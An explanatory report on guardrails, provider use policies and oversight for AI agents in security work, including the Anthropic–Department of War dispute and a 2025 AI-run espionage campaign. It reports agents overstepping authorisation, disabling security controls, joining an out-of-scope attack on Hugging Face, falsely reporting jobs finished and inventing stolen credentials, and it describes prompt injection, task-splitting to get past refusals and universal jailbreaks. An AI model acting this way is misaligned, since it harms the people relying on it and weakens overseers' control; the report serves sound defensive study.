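# Guardrails and Use Policies for AI Agents in Security Settings

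## AI agents in security work and the ways they can cause harm

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. Companies and governments use agents to defend computer networks and test them for weaknesses, and criminals use them to break in. Security agencies, AI companies and legislators say that agents in security settings should run only under guardrails and use policies, because agents act faster than people can check them. A guardrail is a technical limit, inside the model or around it, on what an agent can do or produce. A use policy is a written rule on what people may use an AI system for, made binding by contract, employment or law.

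### The parts of an agent

An AI agent works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers and stops. According to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

The model at the centre of an AI agent, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or block a connection on its own. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. For example, when a company's monitoring system flags a login from an unfamiliar country, the harness gives the model the alert, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model might then request the user's logins over the past month. The harness checks whether the agent has permission to read those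 records, runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model sees next. After a few more rounds, the model may request that the account be locked, and the harness either locks it or holds the request for an analyst. Since the model's requests pass through the harness before they are carried out, the harness is an obvious place for a guardrail.

In the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers, databases and other systems in which the agent acts. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for only the instructions and guardrails, and counts tools separately. Liu's wider sense suits security work better because the same software usually handles instructions, guardrails, credentials and memory.

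An agent's memory includes the text in its current context and any files or databases that persist between sessions. Persistent memory lets an agent follow an investigation for weeks, but anyone who tampers with it can influence what the agent does later. Permissions determine which tools the agent can use, on which systems and with whose credentials. They are often broader than the user intended, and this excess access causes many problems.

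The harness affects an agent's ability as well as its safety. Liu cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5's score on a coding test rose from 48.1% to 95.1% when developers ran it in a loop. This was higher than the score of GPT-4, a stronger model, answering in a single attempt. A buyer therefore learns little about an agent from a test of the model alone.

### What agents do in security work

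The most routine job is sorting alerts. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network, receives more warnings than its analysts can read. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal et al., 2026) cites estimates that the world is short of four to five million security professionals. Agents group related alerts, rank them by risk, discard false alarms and carry out the first investigation. They do well on repetitive, well-defined work but less well on novel attacks and ambiguous signals, where mistakes do the most harm.

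Incident response agents go further, since they may cut off an account or isolate a machine. The survey describes an IBM platform that resolves many incidents within seconds by splitting the work among several agents. Other products only give advice. Lazer and colleagues conclude that better detection does not guarantee safe autonomy and that high-impact decisions still need human oversight. They add that nobody can formally guarantee the safety of response agents when conditions change or an adversary tries to mislead them.

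Google's security consultancy Mandiant puts the mean time to exploit a software flaw at minus seven days, according to a SecurityBrief US article on Mandiant's guidance for agents that find and fix such flaws. This means that attackers start using a flaw, on average, a week before a patch for it exists. Installing patches faster cannot close this gap, so agents that can find flaws before attackers do are appealing. Some companies let the agent propose a repair and leave a developer to apply it.

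In penetration testing, an organisation has its own systems attacked to learn where they are weak. Agents can plan such an attack, carry it out and revise the plan when a step fails. One research system in the survey, RedTeamLLM, comes with isolation, command filtering, audit logs and a kill switch. Commercial platforms such as XBOW give agents more autonomy and report high success rates and newly discovered flaws, but disclose less about their safety constraints. More autonomy helps an agent find more weaknesses, but also brings it closer to being a tool for attackers.

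The stakes are higher still in defence. The survey covers designs for coalition networks in which layers of agents coordinate response and recovery across several organisations and refer high-impact actions to people. It also cites warnings that agents adapting at operational speed could shorten the time for decisions in cyber conflict and so raise the risk of escalation. Work on infrastructure has been more modest. For example, researchers have used language models to look for anomalies in electric-vehicle charging systems, mostly under fixed operating assumptions.

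### Four routes to harm

The word "chaos", common in warnings about agents, covers at least four different problems. A guardrail that works against one of them may do nothing about another.

An AI agent might delete a firewall log, the record of traffic across a network's boundary, for several reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. An employee with something to hide may have asked for the deletion. An email that the agent read may have contained a hidden instruction. The agent may have been told only to free disk space and gone too far. Or a second agent may have wrongly reported that a backup existed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts security risks into user misuse, external attackers and model misbehaviour, which match the first three cases. Errors that spread, as in the fourth case, need their own category because they depend on the connections between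 agents.

**A user directs the agent to do harm.** In September 2026, Google's threat researchers described a suspected financially motivated attacker who used a multi-agent framework to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The agents worked as their operator intended. Anthropic also includes carelessness in this category, such as when a user has the agent run a destructive command without understanding it.

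**An outsider can hijack the agent**, usually through prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox reads a message containing an instruction to forward other messages to a stranger. The weakness comes from the agent's design, because the model receives both the user's instructions and a stranger's email as text and has to work out which has authority. Security agents are especially exposed because much of their job is reading hostile material.

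Hijacking can also work without anything hidden. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, chat, file storage and the power to run commands. One agent gave someone other than its owner the contents of emails that included a Social Security number and bank details. The study collected cases and did not measure rates, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

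**The agent exceeds its task unprompted.** In the opening example of *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some. To measure how common this behaviour is, the researchers built 286 tasks from 44 documented incidents and listed the actions the user had not authorised in each. They ran the tasks on four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model and harness.

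More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Ordinary pressures in the task produced more overstepping than malicious injections did (23.5% against 17.6%), the reverse of what most security planning assumes. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less (14.0% against 21.6%), but this is a correlation, and the tasks that prompt a question may differ from those that don't. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the forbidden actions technically possible, so the overall rate of 19.2% describes how often agents overstep when nothing stops them, not how often they would in a well-guarded deployment.

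*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found similar problems in users' complaints, of which 7.5% concerned an agent that widened its task, 4.2% one that took a consequential step without asking, and 1.3% one that bypassed or disabled a security control. These are shares of complaints, not of all agent use. Such behaviour can be serious in a security setting. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents how about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cyber evaluation in July 2026, although they had recognised that the attack was out of scope.

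**Errors spread through connected agents.** One agent makes a mistake, the next accepts it as valid input, and a third acts on it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls these "cascading reliability failures" and identifies conditions that make them more likely. For example, agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so one is less likely to catch another's error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the original fault and its first symptom. Errors commonly spread when one agent sent another a wrong belief that then became the basis for an action.

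A chain of agents can correct mistakes or amplify them, depending on whether anything in it checks the work. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which agents passed written answers along a chain and the errors shrank. In three-agent chains, a score for false claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, though factual consistency and response quality dropped slightly at each handover. These chains used three different models, and each agent refined the previous answer, which is close to a review process. The results are compatible with those from the 95 runs, which had all failed already and so show how errors travel, but not how often.

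Connected agents can also fail to stop. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to answer each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days, though it used only about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. More worryingly, agents set up background processes with no end condition and reported the job finished.

These routes to harm call for different guardrails. The main guardrails against a user who intends harm are use policies, refusals by the model, misuse classifiers (separate models that screen requests and outputs and can block them), and verified access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. These do little to stop an agent that exceeds its task, because the original request was legitimate. Overreach calls for limits outside the model: narrow permissions, a check on each action, human approval, and a sandbox, which is a closed computing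 environment meant to keep the agent's actions away from other systems. The same limits contain the damage from a hijacking, whatever instructions the injected text contained, while training and input filters are meant to stop the injection from working at all. Spreading errors call for checks at each handover, separation between agents, monitoring, and a reliable way to shut down the whole group.

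### The Five Eyes guidance

The main official advice on this subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and its partners released on 1 May 2026. Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote it: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States.

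The agencies divide the risks into five classes, which NSA (2026) also summarises in its announcement. Most of the examples are invented scenarios.

| Class of risk | What it covers | Example in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent holds more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and, through a procurement agent's broad access, approves payments |
| Design and configuration | Insecure set-up | A support agent relies on permission decisions from start-up, and an attacker reaches account and billing functions |
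| Behaviour | Unexpected or harmful actions, including under manipulation | An agent with the goal of maximum uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots |
| Structure | Failures that arise from links between agents, tools and outside systems | Agents accept another agent's false output as true, and the fault spreads |
| Accountability | Difficulty in tracing what caused an action | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell where the error began |

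These classes describe where a system is weak, whereas the four routes describe where the harm begins, so one class can apply to several routes. Excess privilege does not cause harm by itself, but it makes a hijacking or an honest error far more damaging. Poor accountability mostly matters afterwards, when someone has to work out what happened. Because the agencies wrote for organisations that build or adopt agents, they cover malicious insiders and attacks on an organisation's agents, but say little about criminals who run their own agents.

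They advise organisations to introduce agents in stages, use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping the task may be safer. More detailed recommendations cover access, approval and containment. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), an edition issued in July and last modified in September, keeps the restriction to low-risk tasks.

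Read strictly, that restriction rules out much of what agents already do in security. It might allow them to sort alerts, but not to isolate a hospital's servers during an attack or carry out most penetration testing of live systems. The agencies observe that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities", so their non-binding guidance advises against a practice that they also report is growing.

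### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The agencies conclude that governance, clear responsibility, close monitoring and human supervision are "essential prerequisites". The more general claim to test is that guardrails are a condition of safe autonomy. A condition can be necessary, meaning the result cannot happen without it, or sufficient, meaning it guarantees the result. On an account with two-step login, the right password is necessary to get in but not sufficient.

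If powerful agents ran without guardrails for a long time and did no serious harm, that would undermine the claim that guardrails are necessary. A single serious failure that occurred even though every guardrail worked as designed would refute the claim that they are sufficient.

The authorisation experiments give some support to the claim that guardrails are necessary. With the technical barriers removed, even the best configuration overstepped its authorisation in about one run in ten. Many of those oversteps were trivial, though, so the figure does not show that an unguarded agent would eventually do something serious. It also does not show that any particular guardrail is indispensable. The agencies list human oversight as a prerequisite, while Anthropic argues that oversight can be relaxed if the perimeter is tight enough, and offers a closed container in which its coding agent can run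 unattended. If Anthropic is right, some guardrails are necessary, but they can partly substitute for one another.

Fewer people argue that guardrails are sufficient. Anthropic writes that its own layered defences against prompt injection, even together, "are not a guarantee". Guardrails also limit only the agent that carries them. However well an organisation engineers its own agents, and even if they never make a mistake, it can still lose its data to someone else's agent.

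## Written rules on what agents may be used for

A hospital that uses an AI agent to watch its network has to follow the terms of the company that built the model. It probably also has its own policy on what staff may delegate to the agent, and someone has written instructions for the task. The provider can cut off a customer who breaks its terms, and the hospital can dismiss an employee who breaks its policy. The task instructions are addressed to the agent, which nobody can penalize in a comparable way.

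### Provider use policies

AI companies write their use policies into the contract with the customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through a cloud company or another firm's app. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024 and predates most of the agents that now do security work.

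| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber ban | Long list, mostly of acts done without the system owner's authorisation | Compromising another's system; "malicious or abusive cyber activity" | Content that facilitates phishing, malware or disruption of services |
| Authorised penetration testing | Expressly allowed if lawful | No express exemption; exceptions case by case | No express exemption; general exceptions at Google's discretion |
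| Agents | Users answer for what their agents do | Human review of high-stakes actions | No clause on agents |

Anthropic's cyber section is the most detailed. Anthropic (2025) added it in September 2025, explaining that agents had created new risks of large-scale abuse. Without the owner's authorisation, users may not look for vulnerabilities in a system, break into it, bypass its security controls or build automated tools to compromise many systems at once. The bans on malware and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, do not include this condition. However, every rule in the section exempts lawful security research, testing and tool development on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Work within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, is also exempt. A hired tester therefore appears to be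 allowed to write malicious code to use against a client's network.

Anthropic's real-time filters may stop Claude from helping with work that the policy allows. Anthropic says a block does not in itself mean that the user broke a rule. Testers can apply for adjusted access through its Cyber Verification Program.

OpenAI's rules are harder for a tester to interpret. The tester would have to argue that an attack the client ordered is neither malicious nor a "breach of another's system", or get one of the exceptions that OpenAI grants to particular partners. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. This ban appears next to the one on circumventing OpenAI's safeguards, so it probably refers to tests of OpenAI's models, but a cautious lawyer could read it more broadly.

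Google's policy mainly concerns "generating or distributing content", so its wording suits a chatbot that drafts a phishing email better than an agent that logs in to a server. Google may make exceptions for scientific reasons or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm, but a tester cannot be sure that Google will agree that an exception applies.

Anthropic's clause on agents makes users responsible for the actions their agents take "through tools, browsers, or connected systems", so they cannot avoid the policy by saying that an agent acted on its own. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of prohibited uses, such as having an agent track people's online activity without notice or consent. OpenAI prohibits users of its ChatGPT agent from phishing, impersonating others or concealing the role of AI.

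A rule in OpenAI's general policy may matter more to defenders. It bars customers from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. An electricity company could break this rule by letting an agent disconnect a control system without review, if the disconnection affects people's safety or their access to essential services. Anthropic's nearest equivalent covers equipment that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and the equipment or a separate controller must enforce its safety limits regardless of what the model outputs.

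The penalties mostly concern access. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their use, or suspend or end it. OpenAI may withdraw access or impose unspecified "other penalties", and users can appeal. According to its support page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict their AI products or Google account after repeated ones. Users can appeal these restrictions too. A suspension could badly harm a company that depends on an agent for its defence, but would do much less harm to a criminal with several accounts.

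### The deploying organisation's policy

A provider writes its terms for all its customers and cannot know which of a hospital's servers keep patients alive, so the hospital has to write the rules for those servers itself. Its policy binds staff through their employment and outside firms through their contracts, and those who break it can lose their job or contract. The policy can be stricter than the provider's terms but cannot relax them.

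The Five Eyes agencies name clear responsibility among their prerequisites for using agents. In practice, a policy should name an owner for each agent, list its permitted tasks and forbidden actions, and say when it must refer a decision to a person. An invented policy for the hospital's agent might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of security operations, with a named deputy at night. The owner approves any change to the agent's access and answers for what it does. |
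| Permitted tasks | Group and rank alerts, search login records, draft incident reports, and lock an ordinary user's account for up to an hour. |
| Forbidden actions | Delete or alter logs, change its own permissions, touch medical devices, or contact anyone outside the hospital. |
| Escalation | Any step that would disconnect a clinical system goes to the analyst on call, and after ten minutes without an answer to the owner. The agent waits. |

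The owner should be one person, since members of a team can each assume that someone else is watching. The list of forbidden actions should include things the agent is technically able to do. Experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed that agents sometimes take actions that are possible but not permitted, so an agent's access is a poor guide to what its operator wants.

"The agent waits" is the most debatable entry. Ransomware, which encrypts files and holds them for payment, can spread widely in ten minutes, but an agent that acts without waiting might shut down equipment on a ward. Neither choice is obviously right for every system. The hospital can at least decide with its doctors before an attack, instead of leaving the decision to whoever configured the agent.

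The hospital's policy must also include some of the provider's rules. Suppose an agent built on Claude flags an employee as a likely data thief and recommends suspension. Anthropic treats disciplining a worker as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the recommendation before the hospital acts on it, and the hospital must tell the employee that AI played a part. A security team that usually investigates quietly might not expect to have to tell the employee this.

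### Task instructions and rules of engagement

In penetration testing, the rules of engagement are the written terms on which a client allows a tester to attack its systems. They typically list the systems in scope, the permitted hours, the forbidden techniques, whom to call if something breaks and when to stop. They work as a contract between the client and the testing firm, and a firm that ignores them could lose its fee and its reputation, and possibly face prosecution.

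When an agent does the testing, someone also has to put these terms into its instructions, where they are much less binding. The model is not a party to the contract and faces no penalty for breaking it. It follows the terms only as far as its training leads it to. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had identified the attack as out of scope, so clearer wording on scope would probably not have stopped them. Clearer wording might help more with ordinary overreach, such as the deleted emails, where the user never said that the deletion should wait.

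The text still matters to the people involved because it records what the client authorised. Suppose a testing agent follows a network connection from the client's server to a supplier's server, and the supplier never agreed to a test. The testing firm has then exceeded its contract with the client and lost Anthropic's exemption for authorised testing, so it may have unintentionally broken Anthropic's policy.

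### Military and intelligence use

Armed forces call their own orders on when they may use force "rules of engagement". A government is hard to hold to a use policy because it makes the law, keeps much of its work secret and can punish its suppliers.

Anthropic's public policy bans using its models to develop weapons or operate targeting systems, and OpenAI's requires the company's approval for any national security purpose. Both companies also make separate arrangements with governments. As of January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these terms and is the fullest public account of the department's dispute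 with Anthropic.

The main published US rule on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It permits such weapons, but they must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defences, such as those that protect a base or ship against incoming missiles, are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary may waive it for urgent military need.

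The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the best-known US rule on the subject, excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's network, however little supervision the agent has. The department can also rewrite its own directive, but it needs a supplier's consent to change a contract. That difference helps explain why two clauses in Anthropic's contract caused such a conflict.

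### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to stay within the law would not protect people enough, because AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

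The department objected to a company having any say in the matter. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but told the company that other vendors would never have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record linked this to the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the department had misunderstood, and Amodei told it that the company did not object to the use.

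The department had some reason to worry, since few commanders would want to phone a supplier during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept the department's term. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, even business unrelated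 to the military. In early March, he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with different results. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and misused the first law, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

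Much of the California case concerned what Anthropic could do to a deployed model. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not access, change or shut down Claude on the department's systems, or see what users typed there. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might turn Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and relied instead on the risk that the company might tamper with a future version.

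That argument did better in Washington, where the second law has a broader definition. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported on 25 September that the government had won in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Bot Mutiny gives the reasoning of the two judges in the majority. The law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the judges held that the person need not have a bad motive. They reasoned that the department will need newer models over time, and that Anthropic can change how Claude behaves whenever it trains one. They also held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

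This reading could apply to any AI developer, since they all shape their models through training. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered only subversive or deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company presumed to replace Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but they do not allow the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes US companies to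 punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department as Anthropic's talks collapsed. It said its technology could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It claimed the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, and criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies. Amodei reportedly called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. The Intercept (2026) warned readers not to expect proof that the contract would enforce OpenAI's limits.

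OpenAI's wording has since become more flexible. Under its later principles for national security work, OpenAI will not support decisions on the use of force "without appropriate human judgment and accountability". This wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09 and leaves open what counts as appropriate. OpenAI applies the principles to its work for the department and describes the three original limits as contractual restrictions.

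### Statements after the US-China talks

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) adds that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

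The spoken version leaves out nearly everything that a rule needs. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that an official once approved the software. Nobody has said publicly whether the agreement covers cyber operations or how either country would verify the other's compliance. If one government later accused the other of breaking the agreement, they would first have to argue about what they had agreed to.

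### Whether rules bind only the willing

The obvious objection to all these rules is that they stop only people who intend to obey them, and there is good evidence for this. Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse of its Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026, all after its detailed cyber bans took effect. Anthropic's policy even forbids banned users, who have already broken its rules, from returning under another account.

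The objection is weaker for everyone else. Most organisations that use agents have lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect, and they change their behaviour when a contract forbids something. They can also do considerable damage, either through carelessness or because an agent does more than they intended. A clear policy can reduce carelessness but does less to restrain the agent.

The department's behaviour suggests that even a rule with no technical enforcement can constrain a powerful customer. Anthropic could neither see nor prevent a breach of its two bans, yet the department spent months trying to remove them. A customer planning to ignore the bans would have had less reason to fight over them. Politics may partly explain the department's efforts, though, since Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

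Rules also give a provider grounds to act against people who break them. Nimmo (2025), writing for OpenAI, reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies since February 2024, including some engaged in scams and malicious cyber activity. OpenAI only needed to detect a breach of terms the users had accepted, not prove a crime, before it closed their accounts, so a use policy depends heavily on monitoring.

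Finally, a written rule settles some arguments about blame. If the hospital's agent deletes a log, the policy identifies the owner responsible, and Anthropic's terms prevent the hospital from shifting blame onto the software. That gives the owner a strong reason to remove the agent's permission to delete logs. But blame is hard to assign in classified military work because the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the model. A breach might become known only if someone inside reported it.

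## Refusals, misuse filters and verified access at the model provider

Besides writing rules and closing accounts, a company that hosts its own model can refuse, block or record any request, because every request passes through its computers. These safeguards matter more as models get better at breaking into networks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the hardest simulated corporate network it has built. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model broke in on all twelve attempts without human help, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The model ran without its cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The public version has the safeguards on, so the risk it poses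 depends heavily on how well they work.

### The path of a request

A user might ask an agent to turn a newly published flaw in a mail server into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The first safeguard is the model's training, during which the developer rewards it for declining prohibited requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes training in simulated agent environments, some of them based on real cyber-related traffic, to teach the model to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers.

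The model can use everything in the conversation, so it may refuse if the user mentions that the mail server belongs to a rival. But it cannot check a user's claim to own the server. Refusal training can also weaken from one version to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse).

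SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a similar lapse in biology. An early variant without the separate biological classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused all along, so the classifiers compensated for the gap in training.

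A misuse classifier is separate from the main model, so it can still catch misuse after a user has persuaded the main model to comply. At OpenAI, a fast classifier scans each conversation for sensitive topics and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If these resemble the pattern that precedes harmful output, the system holds back the text while another check examines it.

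Anthropic's classifiers sometimes send a request to an older model rather than ending the conversation. When they detected cyber work in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Opus 4.8 answered instead, so the user got a response without the newer model's skill at attacking systems. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

Classifiers examine only what passes through the model, so they can't establish who owns a given mail server. A classifier that examines one conversation also can't take into account what the user asked the day before. Account-level monitoring fills part of this gap by adding up behaviour over time. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against an account even if a single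 attempt would not.

OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. For these accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use requests (those with both defensive and offensive uses) that it would accept from an ordinary account. The monitors also take in more context.

A provider needs records to monitor use over time. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. Even with records, a provider may not recognise a person who spreads work over several accounts, and it normally cannot see requests sent to a competitor. Apps create another difficulty because thousands of people may use a model through one developer's account. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

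OpenAI suspends accounts as a last resort. It may first watch an account more closely, restrict its access to advanced cyber capabilities or prompt the user to apply for verified access. In serious cases, a provider can also refer the matter to the authorities and warn the victims. These steps can end a campaign and help clean up after it, but the attacker may already have the data by then.

### Campaigns split into harmless-looking tasks

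An agent might receive four requests on different days: to list which of a company's servers face the internet, to find the known flaws in a certain version of mail software, to write a script that tests whether a login page accepts weak passwords, and to summarize a large folder of documents, with the commercially valuable ones first. An IT department could send all four for ordinary reasons, but a thief could send them in exactly the same words.

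The harm depends on how the steps are combined and who owns the systems, and neither is visible in a single request. Blocking every step that could contribute to a theft would block most IT work, while judging each step in isolation would allow the theft. OpenAI's threat model covers users who combine "individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products, and tools", so OpenAI assesses risk for a whole operation or campaign.

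Agents make this harder because, in many systems, one agent plans the work and gives small tasks to others, so each copy of the model handles only a fragment. Legitimate developers also split work this way because it is faster, so splitting alone is not a sign of bad intent. The provider has to put the fragments back together, but it can't always do so. For example, OpenAI's monitor for misaligned agents can't connect certain requests into one history because they have no lasting conversation identifier.

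### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its coding agent, Claude Code. Two months later it disclosed what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

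Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The agent scouted networks, found and exploited weaknesses, collected credentials and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation, such as whether to move from scouting to attack. At its busiest, the agent made several requests a second, which human hackers could not match. It also made things up, claiming to have obtained some credentials that did not work and presenting some public information as secret discoveries.

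Claude's trained refusals didn't stop the campaign because the tasks reached it in pieces that looked like routine security work. Anthropic's later responses were more effective. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It then expanded its detection and developed better classifiers.

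Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the story because it provided the misused product and sells AI for defence. Security researchers criticised the company for leaving out the technical traces others needed to check its account or look for the same intruders. The estimate of 80 to 90% is therefore hard to verify.

Anthropic has reported further misuse since the campaign, and it is no longer surprising for an agent to do most of the work in an attack. Speed is now a bigger problem for the provider. The credential theft that Google reported in September 2026 took less than six hours, and an investigation as long as Anthropic's would have ended more than a week after the theft.

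### How the safeguards have held in tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) has the most useful public test results. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, which must work across a range of prohibited requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They found one in every system they tested, but the time they needed varied widely.

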